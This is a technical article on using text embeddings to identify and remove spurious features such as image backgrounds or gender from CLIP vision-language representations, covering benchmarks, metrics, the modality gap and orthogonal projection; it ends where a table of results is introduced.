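# Using text to specify and remove spurious directions in vision-language embeddings

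## Image-text embeddings, spurious features and how success is measured

Vision-language models such as CLIP turn images and sentences into vectors in a shared space, where a photograph of a duck on a pond lies close to the sentence "a duck on a pond". The model can therefore sort photographs into classes it was not trained to recognise. A user types a description of each class, and the model picks the description nearest to the photograph. But most pictures of waterbirds show water, so the vector for "waterbird" partly encodes water too, and the model misclassifies ducks that stand on grass. Since 2023 researchers have used the vectors of phrases like "water background" to identify the unwanted part of a model's representations and remove it, without retraining the model or labelling any images.

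### From captions to a classifier

OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021. It has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024) puts the training data at over 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions and scores every image against every caption. This gives an N × N table in which N entries belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. The training loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which caption goes with this image?) and each column as the reverse question, and training adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score higher than mismatches. The only supervision is the text people happened to write beside their pictures,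 so a caption that mentions a heron links the word to the reeds and water in the photograph as well as to the bird.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the lengths of the vectors. Once both have length 1, it equals their dot product.

To build a classifier, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "photo of a [class name]", and passes it through the text encoder. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, write the result as

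$$f(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{W}^{\top}\hat{u}/\tau)$$

where û is the normalised embedding of image x, the columns of Ŵ are the normalised class-prompt embeddings, and τ is a temperature that sharpens or flattens the probabilities without changing which class wins. This is an ordinary linear classifier, except that its weights came from sentences instead of labelled examples, hence the name "zero-shot". Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, build on exactly this identity: anyone who edits the embedding of a class prompt has edited the weights of the classifier.

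*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) uses a small calculation to show how such a classifier goes wrong. In the example, "water" and "land" point in opposite directions in the embedding space, as do "waterbird" and "landbird", and the two pairs are at right angles to each other. A photograph of a landbird over water has the embedding 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird. The waterbird prompt has the embedding 0.4 water + 0.6 waterbird, and the landbird prompt has 0.4 land + 0.6 landbird. The photograph scores 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10 with the waterbird prompt and −0.10 with the landbird prompt, so the classifier answers "waterbird", even though the bird has more weight than the background in both prompts. The error occurs only when the water-land direction is present in both the prompts and the photograph. Removing it from the prompts changes the scores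 to −0.18 and 0.18, so the classifier correctly answers "landbird". Removing it from the photograph instead has the same effect.

### Spurious features, shortcuts and groups

A spurious feature is a property that often accompanies a class in the data but does not define it, such as water in photos of ducks. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a particular model relies on for its predictions. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) make this distinction more formally in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*. They say a dataset has a spurious correlation when the presence of a class-independent concept greatly affects which labels occur, and a classifier has one when the presence of a causally unrelated concept significantly changes its predicted probabilities. The distinction matters for removal because deleting a spurious feature repairs nothing if the model never used it.

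A group is the set of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious feature. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst, and the gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy. (Zhang and Ré, like Chuang and colleagues, define both through errors, as the largest expected loss over groups and its distance from the average loss. If the loss simply counts mistakes, the gap is the same number.)

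### Waterbirds, CelebA and FairFace

Most of the experiments use one or more of three datasets.

Waterbirds has two classes, landbird and waterbird, and the spurious feature is the background, which is land or water. Its makers cut birds out of an existing collection of species photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so they could choose how strongly class and background were correlated. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. In the 5,794 test images, each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each.

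These counts show why averages mislead. A classifier that ignores the bird and labels each image by its background would be right on 95% of the training mixture, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious feature, since few of the blond people in the photographs are men. The smallest group has 180 of the 19,962 test images, so a difference of two percentage points in worst-group accuracy is about four photographs. The second class covers all hair that is not blond, but Adila and colleagues describe it in the text prompt as "person with dark hair".

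Gender is clearly a spurious feature of CelebA, but it is much less clear that CLIP uses it as a shortcut. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, found that models with contrastive image-text training had not learned the correlation between gender and hair colour. Zhang and Ré's results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder (a convolutional network) mostly support this finding. The zero-shot classifier reaches 74.0% accuracy on the worst group and 81.9% on average, a modest gap. Zhang and Ré then used CelebA's own labels to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the same frozen embeddings. Average accuracy rose to 94.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 11.9%. Since the embeddings had not changed, the shortcut came from training on the labels. Still, "not learned" slightly overstates the finding,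 because Chuang and colleagues measured a zero-shot gap of 14.9 points with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder (a vision transformer).

FairFace is a set of face photographs with labels for gender, race and age. It is mainly used to test image retrieval, which has no classes and so no worst-group accuracy. Chuang and colleagues query it with prompts of the form "a photo of a [concept] person", filling in ten words such as "smart", "evil" and "friendly", none of which should favour any gender, race or age. They rank the images by similarity to the prompt and look at who appears at the top.

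The measure for this is MaxSkew@k. Let A be the set of possible labels for one attribute, and r(a,k) the share of the top k images that carry label a. Then

$$\mathrm{MaxSkew@}k = \max_{a \in A}\ \log\frac{r_{a,k}}{1/|A|}$$

If 80 of the top 100 results are men and there are two gender labels, the men's term is log(0.8/0.5), about 0.47, and the women's is log(0.2/0.5), about −0.92. MaxSkew@100 is the larger of the two, 0.47. A perfectly even result scores 0, and the maximum is log |A|, where |A| is the number of labels, or about 0.69 for two labels. Because the maximum rises with the number of labels, scores for race and gender are not directly comparable. In Chuang and colleagues' test, untreated CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 0.206 for gender and 0.768 for race at k = 1,000, but the ratio of these scores doesn't simply show how much more biased the results are by race. MaxSkew also compares results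 with an even split regardless of the collection's makeup, so a random draw from a collection that is 70% men would score about 0.34.

### What labels can achieve

Training on labelled images can substantially improve accuracy on the worst group. Zhang and Ré trained adapters, which are small two-layer networks that correct frozen embeddings. Their contrastive loss pulls together distant embeddings of the same class and pushes apart nearby embeddings of different classes. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, this contrastive adapter reached 86.9% accuracy on the worst group. The result is from 2022 and is a historical reference point, but it shows that the frozen embeddings already contained the information a classifier needs to tell the birds apart on either background.

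The adapter needs class labels for training images from the target task, but not group labels. Training on class labels can also lower worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, an ordinary linear probe on the ResNet-50 embeddings reduced it from 36.6% to 7.9%. Removing a spurious direction with text requires only that someone can name the unwanted feature. This leaves the model unchanged and works even when the user can get embeddings from a provider but cannot access the model's weights.

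### Why the published baselines disagree

Papers on this subject report different results, even for models from which nothing has been removed. The table gives results for untreated CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, including those from *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of several methods.

| Source | Class prompt | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
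|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | "This is a picture of a landbird." | 45.3 | 84.4 |
| Păduraru and colleagues | "a photo of a landbird" | 35.2 | 84.2 |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | "a photo of a …" | 31.9 | 83.7 |
| Adila and colleagues | "a landbird" | 27.3 | 88.7 |

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager et al., 2023) follows Chuang and colleagues' set-up and lists the same 45.3%. The other figures span 18 points, which is as large as the improvement some removal methods achieve.

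Prompt wording is an obvious possible explanation for the difference in results. The prompts are the classifier's weights, so two papers with different prompts are testing different classifiers. Changing the text alone can shift accuracy this much. When Adila and colleagues named the backgrounds in the prompts ("waterbird with land background" and so on), worst-group accuracy fell from 27.3% to 10.4% with ViT-L/14 and rose from 27.9% to 43.5% with the smaller ViT-B/32. But naming the backgrounds is a bigger change than replacing "a photo of" with "this is a picture of". Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that the version of their method that needs no group labels was largely insensitive to the template, and that the choice of words for the object mattered more.

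The model may also differ. Păduraru and colleagues used OpenAI's weights. Adila and colleagues used weights from open-clip, a library that offers several versions of ViT-L/14 trained on different data, but don't say which version. No controlled comparison among these papers separates the effect of the prompt from that of the weights, so we can say only that the two together are the probable explanation.

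Average accuracy also depends on how it is computed. Some researchers average over the test images without reweighting, while others weight each group by its share of the training set, a common convention for Waterbirds. The hypothetical classifier that uses only the background scores 50% by the first method and 95% by the second, although its worst-group accuracy is zero in both cases.

The published tables probably use different conventions for average accuracy. For RoboShot, Adila and colleagues' removal method, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list the same worst-group accuracy on ViT-L/14 as the original paper (45.17% against 45.2%) but a much lower average (64.4% against 79.9%). For untreated ResNet-50, Zhang and Ré report 36.6% on the worst group and 92.2% on average, while Chuang and colleagues report 39.6% and 77.3%. Chuang and colleagues nevertheless compare their results with figures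 copied from Zhang and Ré, and conclude that their method's gap between average and worst-group accuracy (4.7 points on ResNet-50) is comparable to or smaller than the contrastive adapter's (5.7). That comparison means little if the two averages follow different conventions. The worst-group figures, 74.0% for their method and 83.7% for the adapter, are safer to compare.

Improvements over each paper's own baseline are useful only when one team has measured both numbers in the same way. With ViT-B/32, Adila and colleagues report that RoboShot raises worst-group accuracy from 27.9% to 54.4%, a gain of 26.5 points. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report the same final accuracy but an untreated baseline of 41.4%, so the gain is 13 points. For the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues on ViT-L/14, accuracy is 58.9% in the later comparison and 68.8% in the original paper. The gains are fairly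 close on that model, at 27 points in the later comparison and 23.5 in the original, but on ResNet-50 they are 25 and 34.

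## When a phrase stands for a direction in the embedding space

Removing the water from a waterbird prompt requires a vector for water. The text encoder returns a vector for any phrase, but that vector encodes the whole phrase, including the fact that it is a short English description of a photograph. A text-defined direction is a vector, or a small set of vectors, computed only from the embeddings of phrases that describe a feature. The four common ways to compute one differ in how much the result contains besides the feature. Below, t("…") stands for the text embedding of a phrase, scaled to length 1.

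### Four ways to build a direction

The simplest direction is the embedding of a single prompt, such as t("This is a water background."). Much of that vector is unrelated to water. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used CLIP's text encoder to embed 5,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The average cosine similarity between two captions was 0.51, whereas the average for random directions in a 512-dimensional space would be close to zero. So about half the squared length of a typical caption embedding lies along one direction common to all the captions.

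Subtracting one prompt's embedding from another's, as in t("a bird on water") − t("a bird on land"), cancels whatever the encoder represents in the same way in both. For example, let s be the shared content, w the direction from land to water, and b the direction for a kind of bird, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The water prompt is 0.8s + 0.6w, the land prompt is 0.8s − 0.6w, and a prompt that describes the kind of bird without a background is 0.8s + 0.6b. Removing the water prompt's direction from the bird prompt leaves about 0.29s − 0.38w + 0.6b, which has less of the shared content and a new component towards land. The difference between the water and land prompts is 1.2w, and removing that direction leaves the bird prompt unchanged.

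One can also use the span of several prompts, meaning every weighted sum of their embeddings. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues use eight prompts, which describe a land background, a forest, a mountain, a wood, a water background, an ocean, a beach and a port. The span contains every difference between two of these prompts, and also the content they share. Removing the shared content does little harm to a classifier if all its class prompts contain the same amount of it, since it then adds equally to every score. Using more prompts makes it less likely that some kind of land or water is missing, but each prompt also adds other content. For example, a port has ships and buildings, and a beach is as much land as water.

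The last construction averages many differences from neutral prompts. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, use it to get one direction for each group g:

$$d_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(t(p_i^{g}) - t(p_i^{0})\right)$$

Here the prompts with superscript g mention the group ("a photo of a man") and those with superscript 0 do not ("a photo of a person"). This works for features with more than two values or no natural opposite. Averaging dilutes the quirks of any one sentence, but not those that run through the whole list. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the direction includes anything more common in one list than in the other. In Gerych and colleagues' lists, "A woman with long hair is smiling" is paired with the neutral "A person with a beard is smiling", so the female direction also points slightly toward long hair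 and away from beards.

### Whether features add up

A difference computed from two bird prompts represents "water instead of land" in general only if it would come out much the same for any other bird. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* states the condition exactly. A set of embeddings is decomposable if each is a sum of one vector per factor:

$$u_{(\text{bird},\,\text{background})} = u_0 + u_{\text{bird}} + u_{\text{background}}$$

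A phrase stands for a direction in the embedding space if and only if the difference between two embeddings does not depend on what the two phrases have in common. For example, changing the background from land to water must add the same vector to the embedding for "landbird" as to the one for "waterbird".

Real encoders satisfy this only approximately, because a word's contribution depends on the words around it. Trager and colleagues show that averaging gives the closest decomposable approximation. The vector for water is the average embedding of all phrases that mention water, minus the average embedding of all phrases. They call such a vector an "ideal word", and it usually differs from the embedding of the word itself. With only two backgrounds, water and land, the ideal word for water is half the water-minus-land difference averaged over birds, so the two vectors point in the same direction.

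Their "green house" example shows the effect of averaging. When the image generator Stable Diffusion receives the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changes the meaning of "green". After they averaged over five colours and four objects and rebuilt the prompt from ideal words, "green" meant the colour again, because that is its meaning beside most objects.

The averaged vectors also classify better than bare phrases. Trager and colleagues compared ideal words with embeddings of phrases such as "image of a [attribute] object" on MIT-States, whose images carry an attribute label and an object label. Ideal words identified the attribute in 21.4% of images and the bare phrases in 19.3%. On UT Zappos, a set of shoe photographs, the figures were 19.2% and 10.3%. These accuracies are low, but ideal words also beat full captions naming both attribute and object, which scored 16.2%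 on MIT-States and 17.1% on UT Zappos. The additive approximation therefore did not reduce accuracy here.

CLIP's training gives a reason to expect approximate additivity. It treats the dot product of an image and a text embedding as a log-probability, up to a constant, and logarithms turn products into sums. Trager and colleagues prove that phrase embeddings are decomposable exactly when the factors are conditionally independent given any image, provided the image embeddings span the whole space. For birds, this means that for a given image, the background named in the caption does not change the odds between "waterbird" and "landbird". Water and waterbirds can be correlated across photographs without violating this condition, so a spurious correlation does not by itself rule out linearity.

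An experiment by Chuang and colleagues suggests that the error in this approximation still matters. Their calibration step uses differences between prompts with the same class and different backgrounds. When they left the class name out of the prompts, worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 fell from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA. If features were exactly additive, the class name would have cancelled out, and omitting it would have made little difference.

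### From text to images across the modality gap

A direction found in text is useful only if it also separates images, but image and text embeddings lie in different regions of the joint space. Liang and colleagues named this offset the modality gap and measured it as the average image embedding minus the average text embedding, which for CLIP has length 0.82 on a sphere of radius 1. They traced the gap to the random starting weights of the two encoders, which place images and texts in separate narrow cones, and to the training loss, which keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation in which a gap appears without those starting conditions, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. The cause is still disputed, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other candidates, such as too little training and captions that carry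 less information than their images. The gap's existence is less controversial, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as common in models of this type.

Suppose that every image embedding equals the embedding of a perfect caption plus one constant vector g. Subtracting one image from another then cancels g, and the difference between a water photograph and a land photograph equals the difference between their captions. The offset also does no damage when one scores an image against a difference of prompts:

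$$(t + g)\cdot(t_1 - t_2) = t\cdot(t_1 - t_2) + g\cdot(t_1 - t_2)$$

The last term is the same for every image, so it cannot change their order. It is zero if g is orthogonal to the differences between texts.

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, measured how closely CLIP meets these conditions. On MS-COCO, the average cosine with the overall gap was 0.94 for the gaps of individual object classes, but only 0.70 for those of single image-caption pairs. The gap was also close to perpendicular to the variation among images, with an average cosine of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. They prove that if the gap is exactly constant and perpendicular, and the embeddings have zero mean apart from the gap, a linear classifier fitted to images with a regularised squared loss has the same loss on the matching captions.

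*Linear Spaces of Meanings* directly tests the claim that differences between embeddings transfer between images and text better than the embeddings themselves do, although only from images to text. The task was to find photographs of a particular garment using a sentence and five example images. Adding the average embedding of the examples to the sentence embedding gave a mean reciprocal rank of 22.1 (100 would mean that the right image always came first). The score rose to 37.0 when Trager and colleagues first subtracted the average embedding of all garments of that type from the examples' average. This subtraction removes what the example garment shares with others of its type and with all other images.

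The gap still causes problems in several situations. The embedding of a bare text prompt contains the average text embedding, so adding it to an image embedding or subtracting it moves the image toward or away from the text region as well as along the feature. A fixed threshold on the cosine between an image and "water background" is unreliable for a similar reason. The offset also varies between individual images. A cosine of 0.70 between a single pair's gap and the average gap means that about half the squared length of the pair's gap lies outside the average direction, although some of this is detail that the caption leaves out.

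A constant shift also no longer cancels exactly once the embeddings are rescaled to length 1. Liang and colleagues moved all the image embeddings by one vector and all the text embeddings by its opposite, and then rescaled them. CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, rose from 54.1% to 56.5% with a narrower gap, while its accuracy on the object images of CIFAR-10 rose from 90.1% to 90.8% with a wider one. Widening the gap to 0.97 also reduced the share of FairFace photographs of white people that CLIP labelled offensively, from 15.7% to 13.7%. Closing the gap therefore does not always help, and *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that no single remedy suits every task.

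### Uneven spread

The embeddings are also unevenly spread within each region. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) studied ViT-B/32 embeddings before they are rescaled to length 1. They found that the image embeddings form one thin shell and the text embeddings another, each a tilted ellipsoid centred well away from the origin. The shells are ellipsoids because some coordinates vary much more than others, and they are tilted because the coordinates vary together. Two of the 512 coordinates are enough to tell every MS-COCO image from every caption.

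Two text-defined directions can be perpendicular even when images' positions along them are correlated. So even if the direction for water is perpendicular to the class direction, an image's position along it may not be statistically independent of its class.

Levi and Gilboa also found that frequent concepts lie nearer the centre of their shell and rare ones further out. A vector near the centre has a higher average cosine with everything else in its modality, so a prompt about a common scene can look similar to many other prompts without any special connection to them. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues examined the effect on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, measuring distance in units of each group's own spread, and found that the "waterbird" prompt was closer on average to landbirds on water than to waterbirds on land. They also prove that two images can have the same cosine with a prompt even if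 one is a much more typical member of the group than the other, so their method rescores images by local density.

### What the cosine between two prompts can prove

Chuang and colleagues use cosines between prompts to measure bias before any image is involved. For Waterbirds they report these values between the two class prompts and the prompts for each background:

| Class prompt | Land | Water |
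|---|---|---|
| "This is a picture of a landbird." | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| "This is a picture of a waterbird." | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Each class's embedding is closer to that of its usual background. Chuang and colleagues infer from this that the classifier uses the background to make its predictions, but the table does not support so strong a conclusion.

Only the differences between these cosines are informative, because ordinary captions already have an average cosine of about 0.5 with one another and these prompts also share most of their wording. A cosine of 0.66 between "landbird" and water, for example, does not mean that the landbird prompt is two-thirds about water. Going from the land prompt to the water prompt raises the cosine with "waterbird" by 0.05 and lowers the cosine with "landbird" by 0.09, a relative shift of 0.14 toward "waterbird". Some of this shift may come from spelling, since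 "landbird" contains "land" and "waterbird" contains "water".

The shift of 0.14 shows that the classifier's weights are not neutral between the two background phrases. This can lead to a mistake only if the photograph also contains the water-land direction, as in Adila and colleagues' calculation, and the evidence from the bird is too weak to outweigh it. In CelebA, one hair-colour prompt has cosines of 0.83 with "male" and 0.78 with "female", and the other has 0.77 and 0.85. The relative shift is 0.13, almost the same as for Waterbirds, yet the untreated ViT-L/14 classifier has a gap of 39.1 points on Waterbirds and only 14.9 on CelebA. Since similar shifts can accompany very different gaps, the cosines are better used to suggest a shortcut than to establish one.

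### Directions from text and directions from labelled images

If labelled images are available, the direction can come from averaging the image embeddings of each group instead of from text. Gerych and colleagues compared the two sources by removing each kind of direction from search queries such as "attractive" or "friendly". They measured how much this reduced the largest discrepancy between a group's share of the top results and its share of the dataset. A score of zero means no discrepancy.

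| Model | Untreated | Text directions | Image directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.048 |
| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 0.135 | 0.161 | 0.047 |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 0.145 | 0.162 | 0.040 |

Text directions slightly reduced the bias in one model and slightly increased it in two. All three changes are small compared with the standard deviations of around 0.05, so text directions appear to have had no clear effect. Image directions removed about two-thirds or more of the bias in every model.

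Part of this advantage is built in, because a query at right angles to the average male image and the average female image has a dot product of zero with both. The men and women in the reference images therefore receive the same average score, whatever the query. Removing a text direction equalizes these scores only to the extent that the direction lines up with the actual difference between the two averages, which is the assumption in question. The image averages also come from the same dataset as the test, and include anything else that differs between the groups there, such as clothing or lighting.

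The text and image directions also differ in how they are calculated. Gerych and colleagues describe the text directions as differences from neutral prompts and the image directions as plain averages, which still contain what all the images share. An experiment that used differences for both would separate the effect of the calculation from the effect of using text or images. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a reasonable list of phrases can miss most of what distinguishes two groups of images.

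### Phrases that make poor directions

Negation is the clearest example of a phrase whose meaning the encoder largely loses. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports a multiple-choice test in which CLIP picked the right caption for 82% of images when that caption named objects that were present, but for only 3% when it said that an object was absent. The training captions are a plausible cause. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that few of them contain negation and that the ones that do often do not match their images. *Not Just What's There* (2026) puts the share of captions containing negation at 0.7% or less.

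*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of a direction for negation in CLIP's embedding space and used it to make the model respond better to words like "no" without retraining. But a direction for negation in general is not a direction for the absence of water. The difference between the embeddings of "a bird without water" and "a bird with water" may mostly capture the word "without". It is safer to name what is there instead, as in "a bird on land". Something like a watermark has no opposite to name, so the safer choice is to subtract a neutral prompt that does not mention it.

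Some features have no common name. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues mention models that were meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on marks specific to each hospital. Someone who has noticed the marks can write "an X-ray with a hospital marker", and the encoder will return a vector, as it does for any string. But they can't tell from the vector whether the training captions ever connected those words with such marks. Testing whether the direction separates images with the mark from images without it requires examples of both.

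Even a familiar name may not help if the feature is a minor part of what the embedding represents. Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues argue in *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) that attributes such as camera angle and colour tone are entangled with the main object. One of their baselines keeps only the part of each image embedding that lies in the span of an attribute's label prompts. If the prompts captured the attribute well, images with the same label should end up close together. On photographs labelled for properties such as camera angle, lighting and lens size, the baseline raised clustering accuracy from 20.8% to 32.2%, while a transformation learned from labelled images reached 51.6%. In image retrieval, the same baseline outperformed the untouched embeddings on two datasets but lowered mean average precision from 25.2 to 21.4 on a third.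 The prompts evidently capture some of each attribute but miss much of it.

Webbed feet pose a different problem, because the phrase is clear but the feature is a real characteristic of waterbirds. Almost no photographs show a landbird with webbed feet, so one cell of the grid behind the additive model is practically empty. The independence condition also fails, because when a photograph leaves the species in doubt, a caption that mentions webbed feet makes "waterbird" much more likely. A direction for webbed feet will therefore overlap with the direction that separates the classes. If the cosine between them is 0.8, removing the webbed-feet direction leaves the class direction with 60% of its length, and the classifier loses valid evidence.

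## Removing a text-defined direction by orthogonal projection

Orthogonal projection deletes the part of an embedding that lies along given directions and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. Researchers used it on word vectors several years before CLIP, and the earlier method deleted information more selectively.

### From word vectors to class prompts

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on news articles. Word2vec gives each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. Differences between the vectors encode relations, so simple arithmetic completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", but it also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

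To find a direction for gender, Bolukbasi et al. (2016) computed the difference between the words in each of ten pairs, such as she and he, daughter and son, and Mary and John. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have several meanings, but a single direction, their first principal component, explained most of the variance. For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the component along this direction and rescaled the result to length 1. They did not neutralise words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen".

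They also used projection to measure how much gender contributes to the similarity between two words. They computed the similarity before and after removing the gender direction, and divided the drop by the original value. The result was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", so most of that similarity came from gender. For "pitcher" and "softball" it was −1%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues credit Schmidt with an independent, simpler method that aimed to remove gender from the embedding entirely by removing one gender dimension per word pair. The version that Chuang and colleagues applied to CLIP is similar in that it removes the whole span of the spurious prompts, not just one main direction, and exempts no words. *SANER* (2024) points out that a prompt such as "a photo of a female doctor" therefore loses its gender even though the user asked for it. This matters more for image search than for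 a bird classifier, whose users never want the background to count.

### The projection matrix

Suppose first that there is one direction a, and that z is the embedding to be cleaned. The part of z along a is the multiple ca that lies closest to z. Minimising the squared distance ‖z − ca‖² gives c = aᵀz / aᵀa, where aᵀz is the dot product of the two vectors. Subtracting ca leaves

$$z - a\,\frac{a^{\top}z}{a^{\top}a} = \left(I - \frac{a a^{\top}}{a^{\top}a}\right)z$$

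The dot product measures how much of a is in z, and dividing by aᵀa makes the result independent of a's length. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

With several directions, the spurious prompts' embeddings become the columns of a matrix A, and each column gets its own coefficient. Minimising ‖z − Ac‖² now gives the equations AᵀAc = Aᵀz. Solving for c and subtracting Ac from z gives the projection matrix that Chuang and colleagues use:

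$$P_0 = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

The factors act on z from right to left. Aᵀ takes the dot product of z with each spurious prompt. AᵀA contains the dot products among the prompts, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for their overlap. A then sums the prompts, weighted by the corrected coefficients, to give the part of z that lies in their span. Subtracting the full product from I gives the matrix that removes this part from z.

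Without the correction, overlapping prompts would remove the same content twice. Let a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8, and let z = (1, 0). The dot products of z with a₁ and a₂ are 1 and 0.8. Subtracting a₁ once and a₂ 0.8 times from z leaves (−0.64, −0.48), a sizeable vector that points roughly the opposite way from z. Multiplying the dot products by the inverse Gram matrix changes the coefficients to 1 and 0, and the result is then zero, as it should be because z lies in the span of a₁ and a₂. CLIP's prompts overlap about this much in practice. *ReCLIP* (2023) gives an average cosine of 0.82 between the text embeddings for the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

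One can also replace the prompt embeddings with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. Their matrix of dot products is the identity, so the projection simplifies to I − UᵀU, where the rows of U are the unit vectors, and no inverse is needed. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses this form, but its directions come from classifiers trained to predict the unwanted attribute instead of from prompts.

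Projection removes every direction spanned by the prompts completely, regardless of its importance. Two paraphrases whose unit-length embeddings have a cosine of 0.98 differ by a vector of length 0.2, which may reflect only a quirk of wording. Projecting out both prompts removes that direction as completely as the one for water. Eight linearly independent prompts therefore always remove eight dimensions. If one prompt's embedding is an exact linear combination of the others, the inverse in the formula does not exist until that prompt is dropped.

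### A landbird on water

In a three-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for the background (positive for water), the second for the kind of bird (positive for waterbirds), and the third for everything else. All the vectors have length 1:

- the waterbird prompt is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64)
- the landbird prompt is (−0.6, −0.48, 0.64)
- a photograph of a landbird on water is (0.8, −0.36, 0.48)

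The photograph scores 0.48 − 0.173 + 0.307 = 0.614 with the waterbird prompt and −0.48 + 0.173 + 0.307 = 0 with the landbird prompt. The classifier predicts "waterbird" because the background adds 0.48 to the waterbird score and the bird subtracts only 0.173.

Let the removed direction be a = (1, 0, 0). P₀ sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the other two, so the prompts become (0, 0.48, 0.64) and (0, −0.48, 0.64). The scores are now 0.134 and 0.48, so the classifier predicts "landbird".

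### Projecting one side or both

The calculation changed only the prompts, although the photograph still contains a good deal of water. Projecting the photograph as well gives (0, −0.36, 0.48) and exactly the same scores. This holds for any P₀ because the matrix is symmetric (it equals its own transpose) and idempotent (applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once). For an image x and a prompt t,

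$$(P_0x)^{\top}(P_0t) = x^{\top}P_0^{\top}P_0\,t = x^{\top}P_0\,t$$

Someone with millions of stored image embeddings can therefore leave them alone and edit two class prompts.

*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple variant called PRISM-mini, in which a language model lists the spurious attributes and the formula above removes their embeddings from both images and text. The paper presents projecting both as an advantage over methods that edit only the text, because it preserves the alignment between the two. But PRISM-mini classifies by plain inner products, so by the identity above, projecting the images as well as the text does not change the scores.

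The equality holds for dot products but not when software rescales the projected vectors to length 1, as it must to compute cosines. In the example, both prompt vectors have length 0.8 after projection and the photograph vector has length 0.6. Rescaling only the prompt vectors gives scores of 0.168 and 0.6, while rescaling the photograph vector too gives 0.28 and 1.

Rescaling can change a decision, depending on which vectors change length. Rescaling an image embedding divides all its class scores by the same number, so the predicted class stays the same. It can change the ranking in image search, though, because an embedding that consisted largely of the removed feature has little length left, and rescaling multiplies its score by more than the others. Rescaling the prompts can change the predicted class even if the image embeddings stay the same. If projection leaves one class prompt with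 length 0.5 and the other with 0.9, and an image has dot products of 0.30 and 0.40 with them, the second class wins before rescaling and the first wins afterwards, by 0.60 to 0.44. Gerych and colleagues show that rescaling also magnifies an embedding's leaning toward features that nobody tried to remove.

### Results with projection alone

In 2023, Chuang and colleagues tested P₀ without their calibration step. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 48.1% with ResNet-50 and from 45.3% to 61.4% with ViT-L/14. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.1%, a difference of three photographs if the worst group is the smallest one.

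The fourth result is unreliable. Chuang and colleagues' table lists the same three numbers for ResNet-50 on CelebA and ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds: 61.4% for the worst group, 86.4% on average and a gap of 25.0 points. The revised version of May 2023 repeats both entries, and a second table in it gives the same numbers for ResNet-50 on CelebA. A coincidence is very unlikely, but either entry could be the copy, so the gain with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds is less certain than it looks. Molahasani and colleagues quote the projection on ViT-L/14 as reaching 45.3% on Waterbirds, but this doesn't settle the matter because 45.3% is the original paper's figure for the untreated model.

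PRISM-mini also uses this formula, but with different phrases. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) before and after projection.

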